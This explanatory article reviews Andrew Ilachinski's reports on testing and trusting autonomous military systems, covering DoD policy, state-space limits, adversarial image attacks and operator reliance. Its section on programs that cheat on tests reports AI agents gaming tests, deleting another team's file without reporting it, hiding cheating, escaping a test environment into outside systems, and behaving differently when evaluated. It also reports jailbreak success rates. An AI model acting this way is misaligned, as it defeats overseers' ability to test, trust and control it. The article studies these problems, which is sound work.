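# Andrew Ilachinski on testing, verification and trust in autonomous military systems

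## The 2017 reports, the terms of testing and the rule for autonomous weapons

Andrew Ilachinski is a theoretical physicist at CNA, a US non-profit organisation that analyses military operations. In two 2017 reports on artificial intelligence in weapons, he argued that the US Defense Department had set a rule for testing autonomous weapons that its own test methods could not satisfy. He came to the question from the study of complex systems. According to his CNA staff biography, *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*, he developed two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, simulations in which each soldier follows a few simple rules and the course of the battle emerges from their interactions. He also worked with neural networks in the early 1990s, when he built a tool for electronic warfare specialists at a naval air station in Washington state.

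Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, reviewed the state of AI and robotics over more than 200 pages and proposed ten further studies. The report is dated January 2017, and CNA released it that June, according to an older CNA biography, *Andrew Ilachinski*. A shorter paper by Ilachinski (2017), *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, followed in October and extended the first report's executive summary. Both texts name the same four gaps in the Pentagon's preparations: commercial AI moves faster than the Pentagon can buy it, officials underrate how unpredictable autonomous systems are, there is no agreed framework for describing autonomy, and engineers design systems separately from the people who plan how forces will use them. His argument about testing is based mainly on the unpredictability, though the slow pace of buying makes the problem worse.

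### Automated and autonomous weapons

Long before 2017, militaries had weapons that act without a human choosing each target. Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, detects incoming missiles and fires on them. Ilachinski classes it as automated because it carries out a small set of preset actions in predictable surroundings. He reserves "autonomous" for a system that can "independently compose and select among alternative courses of action" based on its knowledge of the world, itself and its situation. Such a system must also handle situations that nobody foresaw or programmed it for. He wrote that no weapon yet met this standard.

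The Defense Department defines autonomy differently. Its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when the policy came out. The weapon doesn't have to learn or improvise. Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies a search pattern over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one if it finds it. It fits the department's definition because no human picks the particular radar, but it searches by criteria its programmers fixed beforehand and doesn't make its own plans. The directive's testing rules therefore extend to weapons much simpler than the ones Ilachinski had in mind, and his objections apply most strongly to machines that learn.

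### What testers have to establish

Test and evaluation (T&E) means trying a system and judging from the results whether it performs as needed. Verification and validation are narrower. Ilachinski sums up verification in the question "Did we build the system correctly?" and validation in "Is the system the right solution to the problem?" If the specification for a ship's gun calls for hitting one missile at a time, and the gun does so on every trial, it passes verification. But it fails validation if the enemy fires missiles in pairs, because the navy specified the wrong thing. Certification is the formal acknowledgement that a system meets stated requirements and has passed its tests.

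Ilachinski applies to weapons the definitions of verification and validation in Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, a 2009 document about models and simulations. There, verification means checking that a model matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation means checking how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A weapon does not represent anything, so the two plain questions are needed to adapt these definitions. This causes little trouble for an ordinary weapon, because testers can compare it with a list of requirements instead of the real world. It is more awkward for a system that composes its own actions, because testers have no original to compare it with, as they have the aircraft when they test a flight simulator.

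### The V model and the ordinary process

Engineers typically manage large, complex projects with the V model, named for the shape of its diagram. The left leg runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right leg runs up from parts to the finished system.

In the example of the ship's gun, the navy states its requirement at the top left. The gun must destroy a missile of a given speed before it comes within a given distance of the ship. On the way down, engineers divide that requirement among the parts. The radar must detect the missile at a certain range, the computer must calculate an aim point within a fraction of a second, and the mount must turn fast enough to use it. At the bottom, they build the parts. On the way up, they test each part against its own specification, join the parts and verify the whole gun against the navy's requirement. At the top right, the navy validates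 the gun at sea by firing at target drones in the conditions that the ship will face.

Every test on the right leg has a matching requirement on the left, so the method works only if engineers know on the way down everything that will need a test on the way up. Ilachinski gives the example that if testers will have to simulate the finished system, someone must ask for that capability at the start. The classic V has no step for adding a need once the project has passed a milestone. Testers verify a system only after engineers have put it together, when a fault may cost too much to fix, and they validate the requirements only at the end, when an error in them may make the whole project fail.

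A navy can accept all this for a gun that behaves the same way every day. But if the gun adjusts its tactics from one engagement to the next, the tactics it will use in its second year of service are not on the left leg, so there is no test for them on the right leg.

The process is also slow. Ilachinski gives an average of 91 months, or 7.6 years, from the start of an analysis of alternatives (the study that compares possible ways of meeting a need) to initial operational capability, the point at which forces can first use the system. The average is 81 months for information technology, the category he expects to include most AI purchases. He puts the cycle of technological change at roughly two years and the average personnel rotation at three. On those numbers, a typical system arrives nearly four technology cycles after its planners began comparing the options, and most of the planners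 have moved on. He observes that AI researchers took about as long to go from their first experiments with deep learning on graphics processors to beating a world champion at the board game Go.

For the averages, Ilachinski cites a March 2009 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. The report was about acquiring information technology, so the 91 months may not describe ships or missiles very well. The data were also at least eight years old when he used them.

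The department had also tried to speed up acquisition. In 2014 it introduced the "IT Box", which let the sponsor of an information technology programme change requirements within limits without returning to the senior council that approves them. In January 2015 it replaced its single timeline for acquisitions with six variants, some of which let developers deliver software in successive builds. In Ilachinski's view, neither reform dealt with the particular problems of autonomy, and testers still had no way to judge software that changes itself.

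Ilachinski reports an estimate that testing critical software for conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it. The support for this number looks thin. He cites a 2011 conference paper by Hang, Manolios and Papavasileiou, *Synthesizing cyber-physical architectural models with real-time constraints*. Judging by its title, the paper is about a method of designing systems, not the cost of testing them, so he probably got the ratio second-hand. He adds that software for autonomous behaviour will cost at least as much to test, which is plausible, but he gives no measurement for it.

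### What Directive 3000.09 demanded

The stated aim of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. The directive required developers to put a weapon through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, including an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that arises from the whole system in complex surroundings although nobody wrote it into any part. The weapon also had to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and to be robust enough to minimise failures that might cause unintended engagements. Testers had to allow for enemy action and fit the testing to the harm that a loss of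 control could do.

The controls also had to be easy for trained operators to understand, give traceable feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

In his executive summary, Ilachinski says without qualification that existing practice made no allowance for the italicized parts of these demands. The department's testers worked in closed, scripted environments, which had no surprises or adversaries who adapted. He is more guarded in the main text, where he anticipates that few if any existing practices are adequate "in their current form". The guarded claim is better supported, because he argues from the general properties of complex systems and from a list of gaps that a Pentagon working group published in 2015, not from the test records of particular weapons.

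The apparent size of the gap also depends on how strictly one reads the rule. On a strict reading, developers have to analyse in advance behaviour that nobody can anticipate, which is close to a contradiction. A looser reading is possible because the directive refers to minimising failures, not ruling them out, and ties the testing to the possible consequences. On that reading, developers must look for surprises, and look harder where a mistake would do more damage, but they need not prove that none remain. Ilachinski's complaint still holds in a weaker form, because testers would need methods for the search, and he found that the department had set the policy without supplying them.

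### Whether the directive bans such weapons

Ilachinski contradicts himself on what the directive allows. He writes in a footnote to his summary that it "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons, and he repeats the point in the main text. But two pages later he quotes a clause on exceptions and concludes that development is "not strictly forbidden".

The later statement is right. The ordinary rules covered some kinds of weapon, including those that attack only targets a human operator has selected and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment. To go outside those rules, a developer needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reads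 the 2012 policy the same way in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. CSIS describes a demanding senior review for weapons without an exemption, but no ban and no requirement for a "human in the loop". When the department revised the directive, a Pentagon official said it does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

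The error matters because senior officials can approve a lethal autonomous weapon, whereas under a ban nobody would have to certify one. The officials need evidence to decide, and much of it has to come from the tests whose adequacy Ilachinski doubts.

### Revisions since 2012

The department issued Change 1 to the directive on 8 May 2017, after the date on Ilachinski's main report but a month before the report's release. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) fully replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023, and the document grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added paragraphs of ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a new working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development. These additions help officials steer a weapon through review but don't include a test method.

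*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the department's own news service, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new version an inadequate response to the dangers, but also found that it did not radically change the original. Since the department and one of its critics agree on this, the testing demands probably stayed much the same. The 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

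On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, now titled secretary of war, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September, and requires the secretary to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this gives the policy its first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published an argument for tightening the directive's definitions. Press coverage up to early December mentions no new text, though the department may have finished one without publishing it.

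The memorandum bears more directly on testing than the reported changes of 2023 do. In it, the White House gave the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. It also asked for plans for an AI test range. The memorandum's definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". The V model fits that definition poorly because its tests all derive from intended conditions. The memorandum also calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so testers may have to meet the wider standard in less time. Officials can classify the new methods, and if they do, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the methods supply what Ilachinski found missing.

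## Testing a learning system before it is fielded

The test methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 will have to deal with problems that a Pentagon working group listed in 2015. The group belonged to a body that coordinates the Defense Department's research on autonomy. Ilachinski reports that it held several workshops in 2013 to work out why autonomous systems are so hard to test. According to a department briefing, officials signed the group's charter in 2014 and its strategy in 2015.

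Ilachinski took his list of obstacles from the 2015 memo. Three of them concern the machine and its surroundings: there are too many states to test, the environment changes, and the parts together may do things nobody planned. A fourth, how far operators trust the machine, is a separate problem. His own contribution was mainly a theory of why unplanned behaviour is bound to appear.

### The number of cases

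The state space is the set of all conditions that a system and its surroundings can be in. Ilachinski, summarizing the memo, writes that an autonomous system has a "near infinite" number of these conditions. The number is finite, but a small example shows why that helps a tester little.

Suppose that the behaviour of a ship's gun depends on twenty conditions, such as the wind, the height of the waves and the speed of the missile, and that testers divide each condition into five levels. That gives 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that runs a million cases a second would need three years to test them all. If the engineers discover ten more conditions that matter, the same simulator would need about 30 million years, because each new condition multiplies the number of cases by five. A thousand simulators would cut the first job to roughly a day, but the second would still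 take about 30,000 years.

This count treats each case in isolation, but a system with memory may respond to the same missile differently after a false alarm, so testers would also have to try sequences. Testing every pair of successive states at the same rate of a million cases a second would take nearly 300 trillion years. Many of those pairs can't occur (the sea doesn't go from calm to storm in a second, for example), but testers could discard almost all of them and still have too many left to test. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the department, describe the same "state-space explosion". They list the contents of memory among its causes, along with inputs, mission contexts and possible courses of action.

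The memo also warns that the software may be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This applies to fewer systems than the warning suggests. Much of modern AI runs on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that engineers set by training on examples. Once the engineers freeze the weights, the network gives the same output for the same input, apart from deliberate randomness and small hardware effects. Testing is still difficult because the same input rarely comes up twice.

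### Why testers can usually sample

Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take almost 600,000 years to test at a million a second. Programmers trust it after a few dozen tests because they can read the code, see that it treats all ordinary numbers alike, and concentrate on the extremes where the sum becomes too large to store. So the size of the state space can't be the whole objection, because it would also rule out this simple routine.

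Testers need a sound way to infer how a system will behave in cases they haven't tried from the cases they have. One way is to rely on continuity. If a gun hits its target in winds of 10 and 20 knots, engineers infer that it will hit at 15. In OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage*, Marilyn Wolf, an engineering professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, gives the example of ISO 26262, a car safety standard that follows the V model. She points out that such methods use continuity to infer how a system behaves in other parts of the design space.

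Testers can also estimate the failure rate statistically, which works even if neighbouring cases behave differently. If they draw 3,000 cases at random from the conditions of actual use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they need about three million trials without a failure. But the sample has to match actual use, and nobody knows how often each condition will come up in the next war. An enemy who finds a rare case that makes the weapon fail will also try to produce it whenever he can.

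### When similar inputs give different results

Ilachinski's evidence that continuity can fail comes from image recognition. In an experiment that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2015, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the image so slightly that a person could see no difference, and the network labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence according to Ilachinski's slides for CNA's 2019 panel *What is AI?*

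The method is simple. Training uses a loss function, J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each pixel value, the researchers calculated whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise J. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each change is too small to see, but an image of ordinary size contains more than 100,000 values, and that many small changes in the harmful direction add up to a large change in the output.

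Ilachinski mistakenly calls the added pattern a "random image". The mistake matters for testing because few of the possible small changes cause this kind of failure, and random noise of the same strength seldom changes the label. A tester who added random noise to a thousand panda images might well pass the network, while an attacker who could calculate the slopes would defeat it on the first attempt.

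He also cites a 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who produced images that meant nothing to people but that networks classified with 99.99% confidence. One network labelled what looked like television static as a lion. An operator therefore can't rely on a high confidence score as evidence that an input resembles the network's training data. Ilachinski also reports that the same altered images often fool networks with other designs or other training data, so a second network isn't necessarily a good backup.

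This problem is called brittleness, which means that a system performs well on familiar inputs but fails abruptly on slightly different ones. Ilachinski returned to it repeatedly after 2017, while he was also discussing AI research on CNA's podcast *AI with AI*. The 2019 slides carry the heading "When NNs don't work, they can be unpredictably bad!" and add attacks that change a single pixel or place a printed patch in the scene. One study on the slides, *The Elephant in the Room*, tested something closer to what a weapon would meet by accident. Its researchers pasted an object such as an elephant into a picture of a room, without adding calculated noise, and the software then missed or mislabelled other things in the picture.

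The panda network is now more than a decade old. Training on altered images has made later networks harder to fool, but not immune. Much of the current work on attacks concerns language models, where the attacker changes words instead of pixels. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, includes "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. This is a different failure from mislabelling a panda. In late 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but a determined enemy can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.

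The Pentagon's testers still consider the basic problem unsolved. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

### Surroundings that change

The second obstacle the working group listed was the environment. An autonomous weapon is most useful in places where its designers never tested it, and its own actions change what it encounters next. If it turns left, its camera records a different street than if it turns right. Ilachinski writes that testers cannot specify its behaviour "in situ", but he evidently means in isolation, because he argues that they have to test the machine and its surroundings together.

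Even conventional software, which does not learn or improvise, can fail this way. Ilachinski mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem because it had not covered the crossing, an ordinary event on a Pacific flight.

Testers can reasonably assume that people will cope with new surroundings. IDA's *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* gives the example of an 18-year-old, whose walking nobody needs to test separately on sand, snow and asphalt. Years of experience have shown that people have a general method of walking. A robot that walks well on asphalt may have learned a method that works only there, so testers need evidence for each surface or evidence that the method is general.

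Whether what a system learns is general depends partly on its training data. The image classifiers Ilachinski described learned from 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. He thought the military would have to collect and label its own data, because commercial pictures don't show what a weapon's sensors pick up in combat. He also thought the data might contain patterns unrelated to the task. His 2019 slides describe a medical system that learned to associate colon cancer with the clinics where doctors had sent the patients, instead of with signs of the disease. Such a system can score well on test records from the same hospitals and fail at a new one. DoD's 2025 guidebook still lists the realism, availability and adequacy of data among the problems testers face.

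Some of what Ilachinski wrote about unfamiliar surroundings is out of date. He argued that a machine would have to reason about what it could not recognise, and that computers were far behind people at generalising from examples and at inferring the most likely explanation, as a doctor does from symptoms. The AI of 2016 did best on tasks that take a person a few seconds. Those gaps have largely closed. General-purpose models now reason through many steps in software and mathematics, and they can often do a new task from a description or a few examples. A weapon built on such a model should cope with more situations that its designers did not plan for. But it could also choose from many more actions, so testers would have more behaviour to examine.

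### Emergent behaviour and accidents

Testers can check every part of a system and still miss what the parts do together. One of Ilachinski's examples is the stock market crash of May 2010. In the account he cites, a large investor's program sold futures contracts very quickly, which raised trading volume. The program responded to higher volume by selling more, so it reacted to its own sales. The fall in prices spread to the wider market, although nobody had designed the program to cause a crash. A test against recorded prices would probably have missed the problem, because recorded prices don't respond to sales.

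The working group had named emergent behaviour as an obstacle. Ilachinski connected it to the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which many parts adjust to one another and the whole is hard to predict from them. He argues that an unmanned vehicle is such a system because its perception, navigation, planning and targeting affect one another. A swarm adds the interactions between vehicles. He cites a 2008 article by F. Macias on testing unmanned systems when making the comparison, which wasn't entirely new.

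Ilachinski then draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, a small fault can have large effects that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread too fast for anyone to isolate the faulty part. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents, whatever safeguards their designers add. Ilachinski puts autonomous weapons in this group.

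His main illustration is the 1979 crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago. Slats on the left wing retracted, and two warning systems stopped working. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these failures, but not with all three during a critical part of the flight. The passage Ilachinski quotes from the investigators traces all three failures to the loss of an engine and its mounting, though he presents the crash as a case of seemingly unrelated events that happened to line up. The crash is therefore better evidence for tight coupling than for bad luck. Testers who disabled one component at a time would not have found the fatal combination.

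Perrow's theory doesn't provide the accident rate that officials need to decide whether to field a weapon. Almost any machine will have an accident eventually. If a weapon has a constant one-in-a-million risk of an accident per mission, the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 missions is about 10%. For a weapon with a one-in-a-thousand risk, an accident is practically certain over the same number of missions. A commander would treat these weapons very differently, even though accidents are "inevitable" with both.

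### How far the unpredictability goes

Ilachinski also makes the stronger claim that all sufficiently complex systems are "guaranteed to display fundamentally unpredictable behaviors". His best argument for this uses a toy model called rule 110, which consists of an endless row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table with eight entries, yet mathematicians have proved that, with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing had shown that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no general procedure can predict what will eventually happen to every starting row.

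Ilachinski concedes in a footnote that the proof holds strictly only for infinite systems, or for finite ones that can grow without limit. A weapon's computer has a fixed memory, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The weapon's behaviour may still be far too complicated to work out in practice, but that is the same state-space problem as before. Turing's result also rules out only a method that works for every program, so engineers can still prove things about a particular one.

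Rule 110 has some predictable properties. An all-white row stays white forever. Because each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, a change in one cell cannot affect a cell 100 places away in fewer than 100 steps. In the presentation *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments*, the Australian defence researcher Reid (2016) similarly says that chaotic systems may contain strong regularities even though their future states are unpredictable. Reid also conjectures that these systems can go through deceptively long stretches that look predictable, which is a reason not to trust a run of good test results too much.

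Another difficulty is that nobody can say which weapons are "sufficiently complex", because, as Ilachinski acknowledges, researchers have no agreed definition of complexity or emergence. Elsewhere in the report he is more moderate, and advises modellers to focus less on predicting specific behaviours and more on the causes of whole classes of behaviour.

Testers can therefore focus on whether the system's behaviour stays within acceptable limits. Engineers can sometimes guarantee this without predicting the behaviour in detail. For example, a mechanical stop can keep a ship's gun from pointing at its own bridge, whatever the targeting software does. Run-time assurance applies the same idea in software. A limit such as "never fire at an airliner" is much harder to enforce, because the machine must first recognise the airliner, and recognition is the brittle part. Ilachinski's claim that unpredictability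 is guaranteed is too strong, but the errors that matter most can still happen within any limits that allow the weapon to fire.

### Programs that cheat on tests

One of the failures in Ilachinski's 2017 report undermines testing itself, because a program raised a measure of usefulness without doing anything useful. EURISKO, an early self-improving program by Douglas Lenat, generated new rules of thumb and ranked them by usefulness. In an incident that Ilachinski dates to 1982, one rule kept rising in rank although it served no apparent purpose. The program had entered its own name as the creator of an earlier rule and kept adding to that rule's rank.

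By 2019 Ilachinski seems to have had less patience with stories about cheating AI. In his slides for CNA, he put two such headlines on a page about "persistent hype", though he may have objected to the headlines more than to the research behind them.

AI developers now call this behaviour reward hacking, and testers measure it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Gray Swan puts the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

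Ilachinski's EURISKO example was an anecdote. These tests confirm that the problem is real and common, but they count against the idea that a given level of complexity brings a fixed amount of it. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the rate must depend a good deal on how developers build and train their models.

Low rates in one set of tests aren't conclusive. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Gray Swan results, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment the same month and into the systems of Hugging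 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

A test is also a poor guide if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This finding doesn't show that the model cheats more outside tests, but it makes the 0.8% rate harder to interpret.

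All these results come from general-purpose models that work on computer tasks. A missile's image classifier is unlikely to represent being in a test in any comparable way. The concern is greater for a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to plan its actions. A simpler learning system could still develop a version of the problem without any awareness of being tested. A test range has the same coordinates every day, staged targets, and safety crews in known places. If a weapon learns there, its good behaviour may come to depend on those cues, much as the medical system's diagnoses depended on the clinic.

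## Deciding how far to trust a system and when to certify it again

The working group's fourth obstacle is that operators who can't tell when a weapon is reliable may use it at the wrong time, or not use it at all, even if testers do everything right. Ilachinski considers trust a key reason autonomy is so hard to certify. He takes his definition from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, who called trust "an attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose.

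Trust is a person's attitude, so testers can't measure it by examining the machine. Ilachinski writes that trust grows as an operator trains with a system, partly from measured results and partly from a subjective sense of how it behaves, and that it can later weaken. Two crews could watch the same ship's gun pass the same trials and form different opinions of it. He also cites research showing that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. A machine can't repair the damage with a quick confession or explanation, as a colleague often can. He argues that, for these reasons, a scripted test of the machine alone cannot establish trust. He adds that trust has no absolute measure, and that one can only describe how much it has changed from its starting point.

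Ilachinski reproduces Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger's list of nine "dimensions" of trust. Some, such as reliability and the false-alarm rate, are properties of the machine that testers can count. Others, such as perceived competence, exist only in the operator's mind. Testers can also count how often operators accept the machine's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. These counts measure reliance rather than the attitude behind it, but reliance is what affects the outcome of an engagement.

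Ilachinski writes that too much trust in a system leads to "abuse" and too little to "disuse". Researchers on automation usually call over-reliance misuse, and keep "abuse" for designers who automate a task without considering the people who will have to work with the result. A crew misuses the ship's gun if it leaves it on automatic in conditions that confuse the radar. Disuse would be switching the gun off after a few false alarms and then failing to stop a missile it would have hit.

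### A worked example

Suppose a machine identifies targets correctly 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke, and each condition occurs half the time. The operator alone is right 75% of the time in either condition.

| When the operator relies on the machine | Correct in clear air | Correct in smoke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
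| Only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Only in smoke | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

If a test report gave only average accuracy, the machine and the operator would appear equally accurate. The extra 7.5 points come entirely from calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. An operator who relies on the machine where it is less accurate than they are, and on their own judgment where it is more accurate, does worse than one who never uses the machine.

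The operator also has to recognise the conditions. If he misjudges them a fraction e of the time and loses 15 points each time, his average is 82.5 − 15e. This is 79.5% with one misjudgement in five, and it falls back to 75% if he is guessing.

The mix of conditions matters too. If a battle is smoky 80% of the time, an operator who always relies on the machine drops to 66%, while one with calibrated trust still gets 78%. Testers could therefore help operators by reporting accuracy separately for each condition. To find out whether operators act on those figures, testers would have to test the crew and the machine together, without announcing when the smoke is coming.

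### The Defense Science Board's barriers

Ilachinski takes six barriers to trust from the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Two of them explain why calibration is harder in practice than in the example. A machine may use different sensors from its human teammates and reason differently, so conditions that cause it problems may look harmless to them. It may also be unable to detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, such as when an enemy is feeding it false GPS signals.

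The board also wanted teammates to be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it in time. It wanted them to have a permanent, understandable record of the machine's reasoning afterwards, but Ilachinski leaves this last requirement out of his summary.

Another barrier is that people and machines may have different goals. The board gives the example of an airliner whose crew is trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer commands a climb to abandon the landing. It attributes many of the 1990s airline accidents "associated with automation" to such conflicts. Ilachinski omits that qualification, so his version seems to refer to the decade's airline accidents in general.

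The board also listed slow interfaces, such as pointing and clicking with a mouse, as a barrier. Ilachinski thought spoken dialogue would be ideal but was beyond the technology of the time. Machines can now hold spoken conversations, but people may trust a fluent machine more than its accuracy justifies. The sixth barrier is that the machine learns, so a crew's experience with it may no longer apply once it has changed.

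Ilachinski complains that the Defense Science Board's study "offers only a tepid definition of trust" and little guidance on applying it. He is right about the definition, since the board calls trust "complex and multidimensional" and soon moves on to trustworthiness, which it associates with competence, reliability and integrity. His complaint about guidance is less fair, because the board suggests giving operators a history of the machine's training, much as they would know a colleague's rank and service record, and having people and machines rehearse missions together. It also warns against under-trust as well as over-trust. But neither the board nor Ilachinski gives a method for working out how much trust a particular machine deserves.

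### An experiment on reliance

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, and some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent.

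Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make their calibration worse by moving them from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, without a weapon crew's training or the danger of a real attack.

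### Four cases of reliance

The best-known case of an operator who rightly distrusted a machine is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same call, so the outcome alone doesn't show that Petrov's trust was well calibrated. His specific reasons for doubting this alarm are better evidence.

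Writers often use the USS *Vincennes* as the opposite example. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer describes a crew who believed the ship's Aegis combat system had identified a fighter, and who wouldn't challenge the computer.

The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded instead that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the expected attack had probably distorted how the crew read its data. The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. The military signal may have come from another aircraft at the Iranian airport, because an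 operator had left his equipment set to that location.

On this evidence the crew made too little use of correct information, which is closer to disuse than to blind trust. But Aegis also contributed, because its large displays did not show altitude. In the middle of a surface battle, operators had to work out from a series of numbers on a smaller screen whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Defense Science Board later described this kind of interface problem, and a test that checked only whether Aegis tracked aircraft accurately would have missed it.

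The Tesla crash of May 2016 is a clearer case of misuse. Ilachinski mentions it only in passing, while summarising the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons, and says it killed "a passenger". The man who died was the driver, who was required to supervise Tesla's Autopilot. His car drove into the side of a truck that was crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2017) found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the journey and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's over-reliance on automation. It also faulted a design that let him disengage from driving for so long.

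Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic, so thirty-seven uneventful minutes gave the driver little evidence about whether it would stop for a truck, though they probably raised his trust in it. People who are busy with something else are also bad at suddenly taking over from automation, as the Defense Science Board warned, so a human supervisor is a weak safeguard when a system works well enough that the supervisor's attention drifts.

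The most serious recent allegation of over-reliance on AI concerns a US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies to the US military, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

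A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, so the pace alone doesn't prove that people approved strikes without looking. Investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on this target, what Maven showed them and how often they rejected its suggestions. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful reviewer could have approved the strike, unless the display showed the age of the data.

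### Performance and understanding

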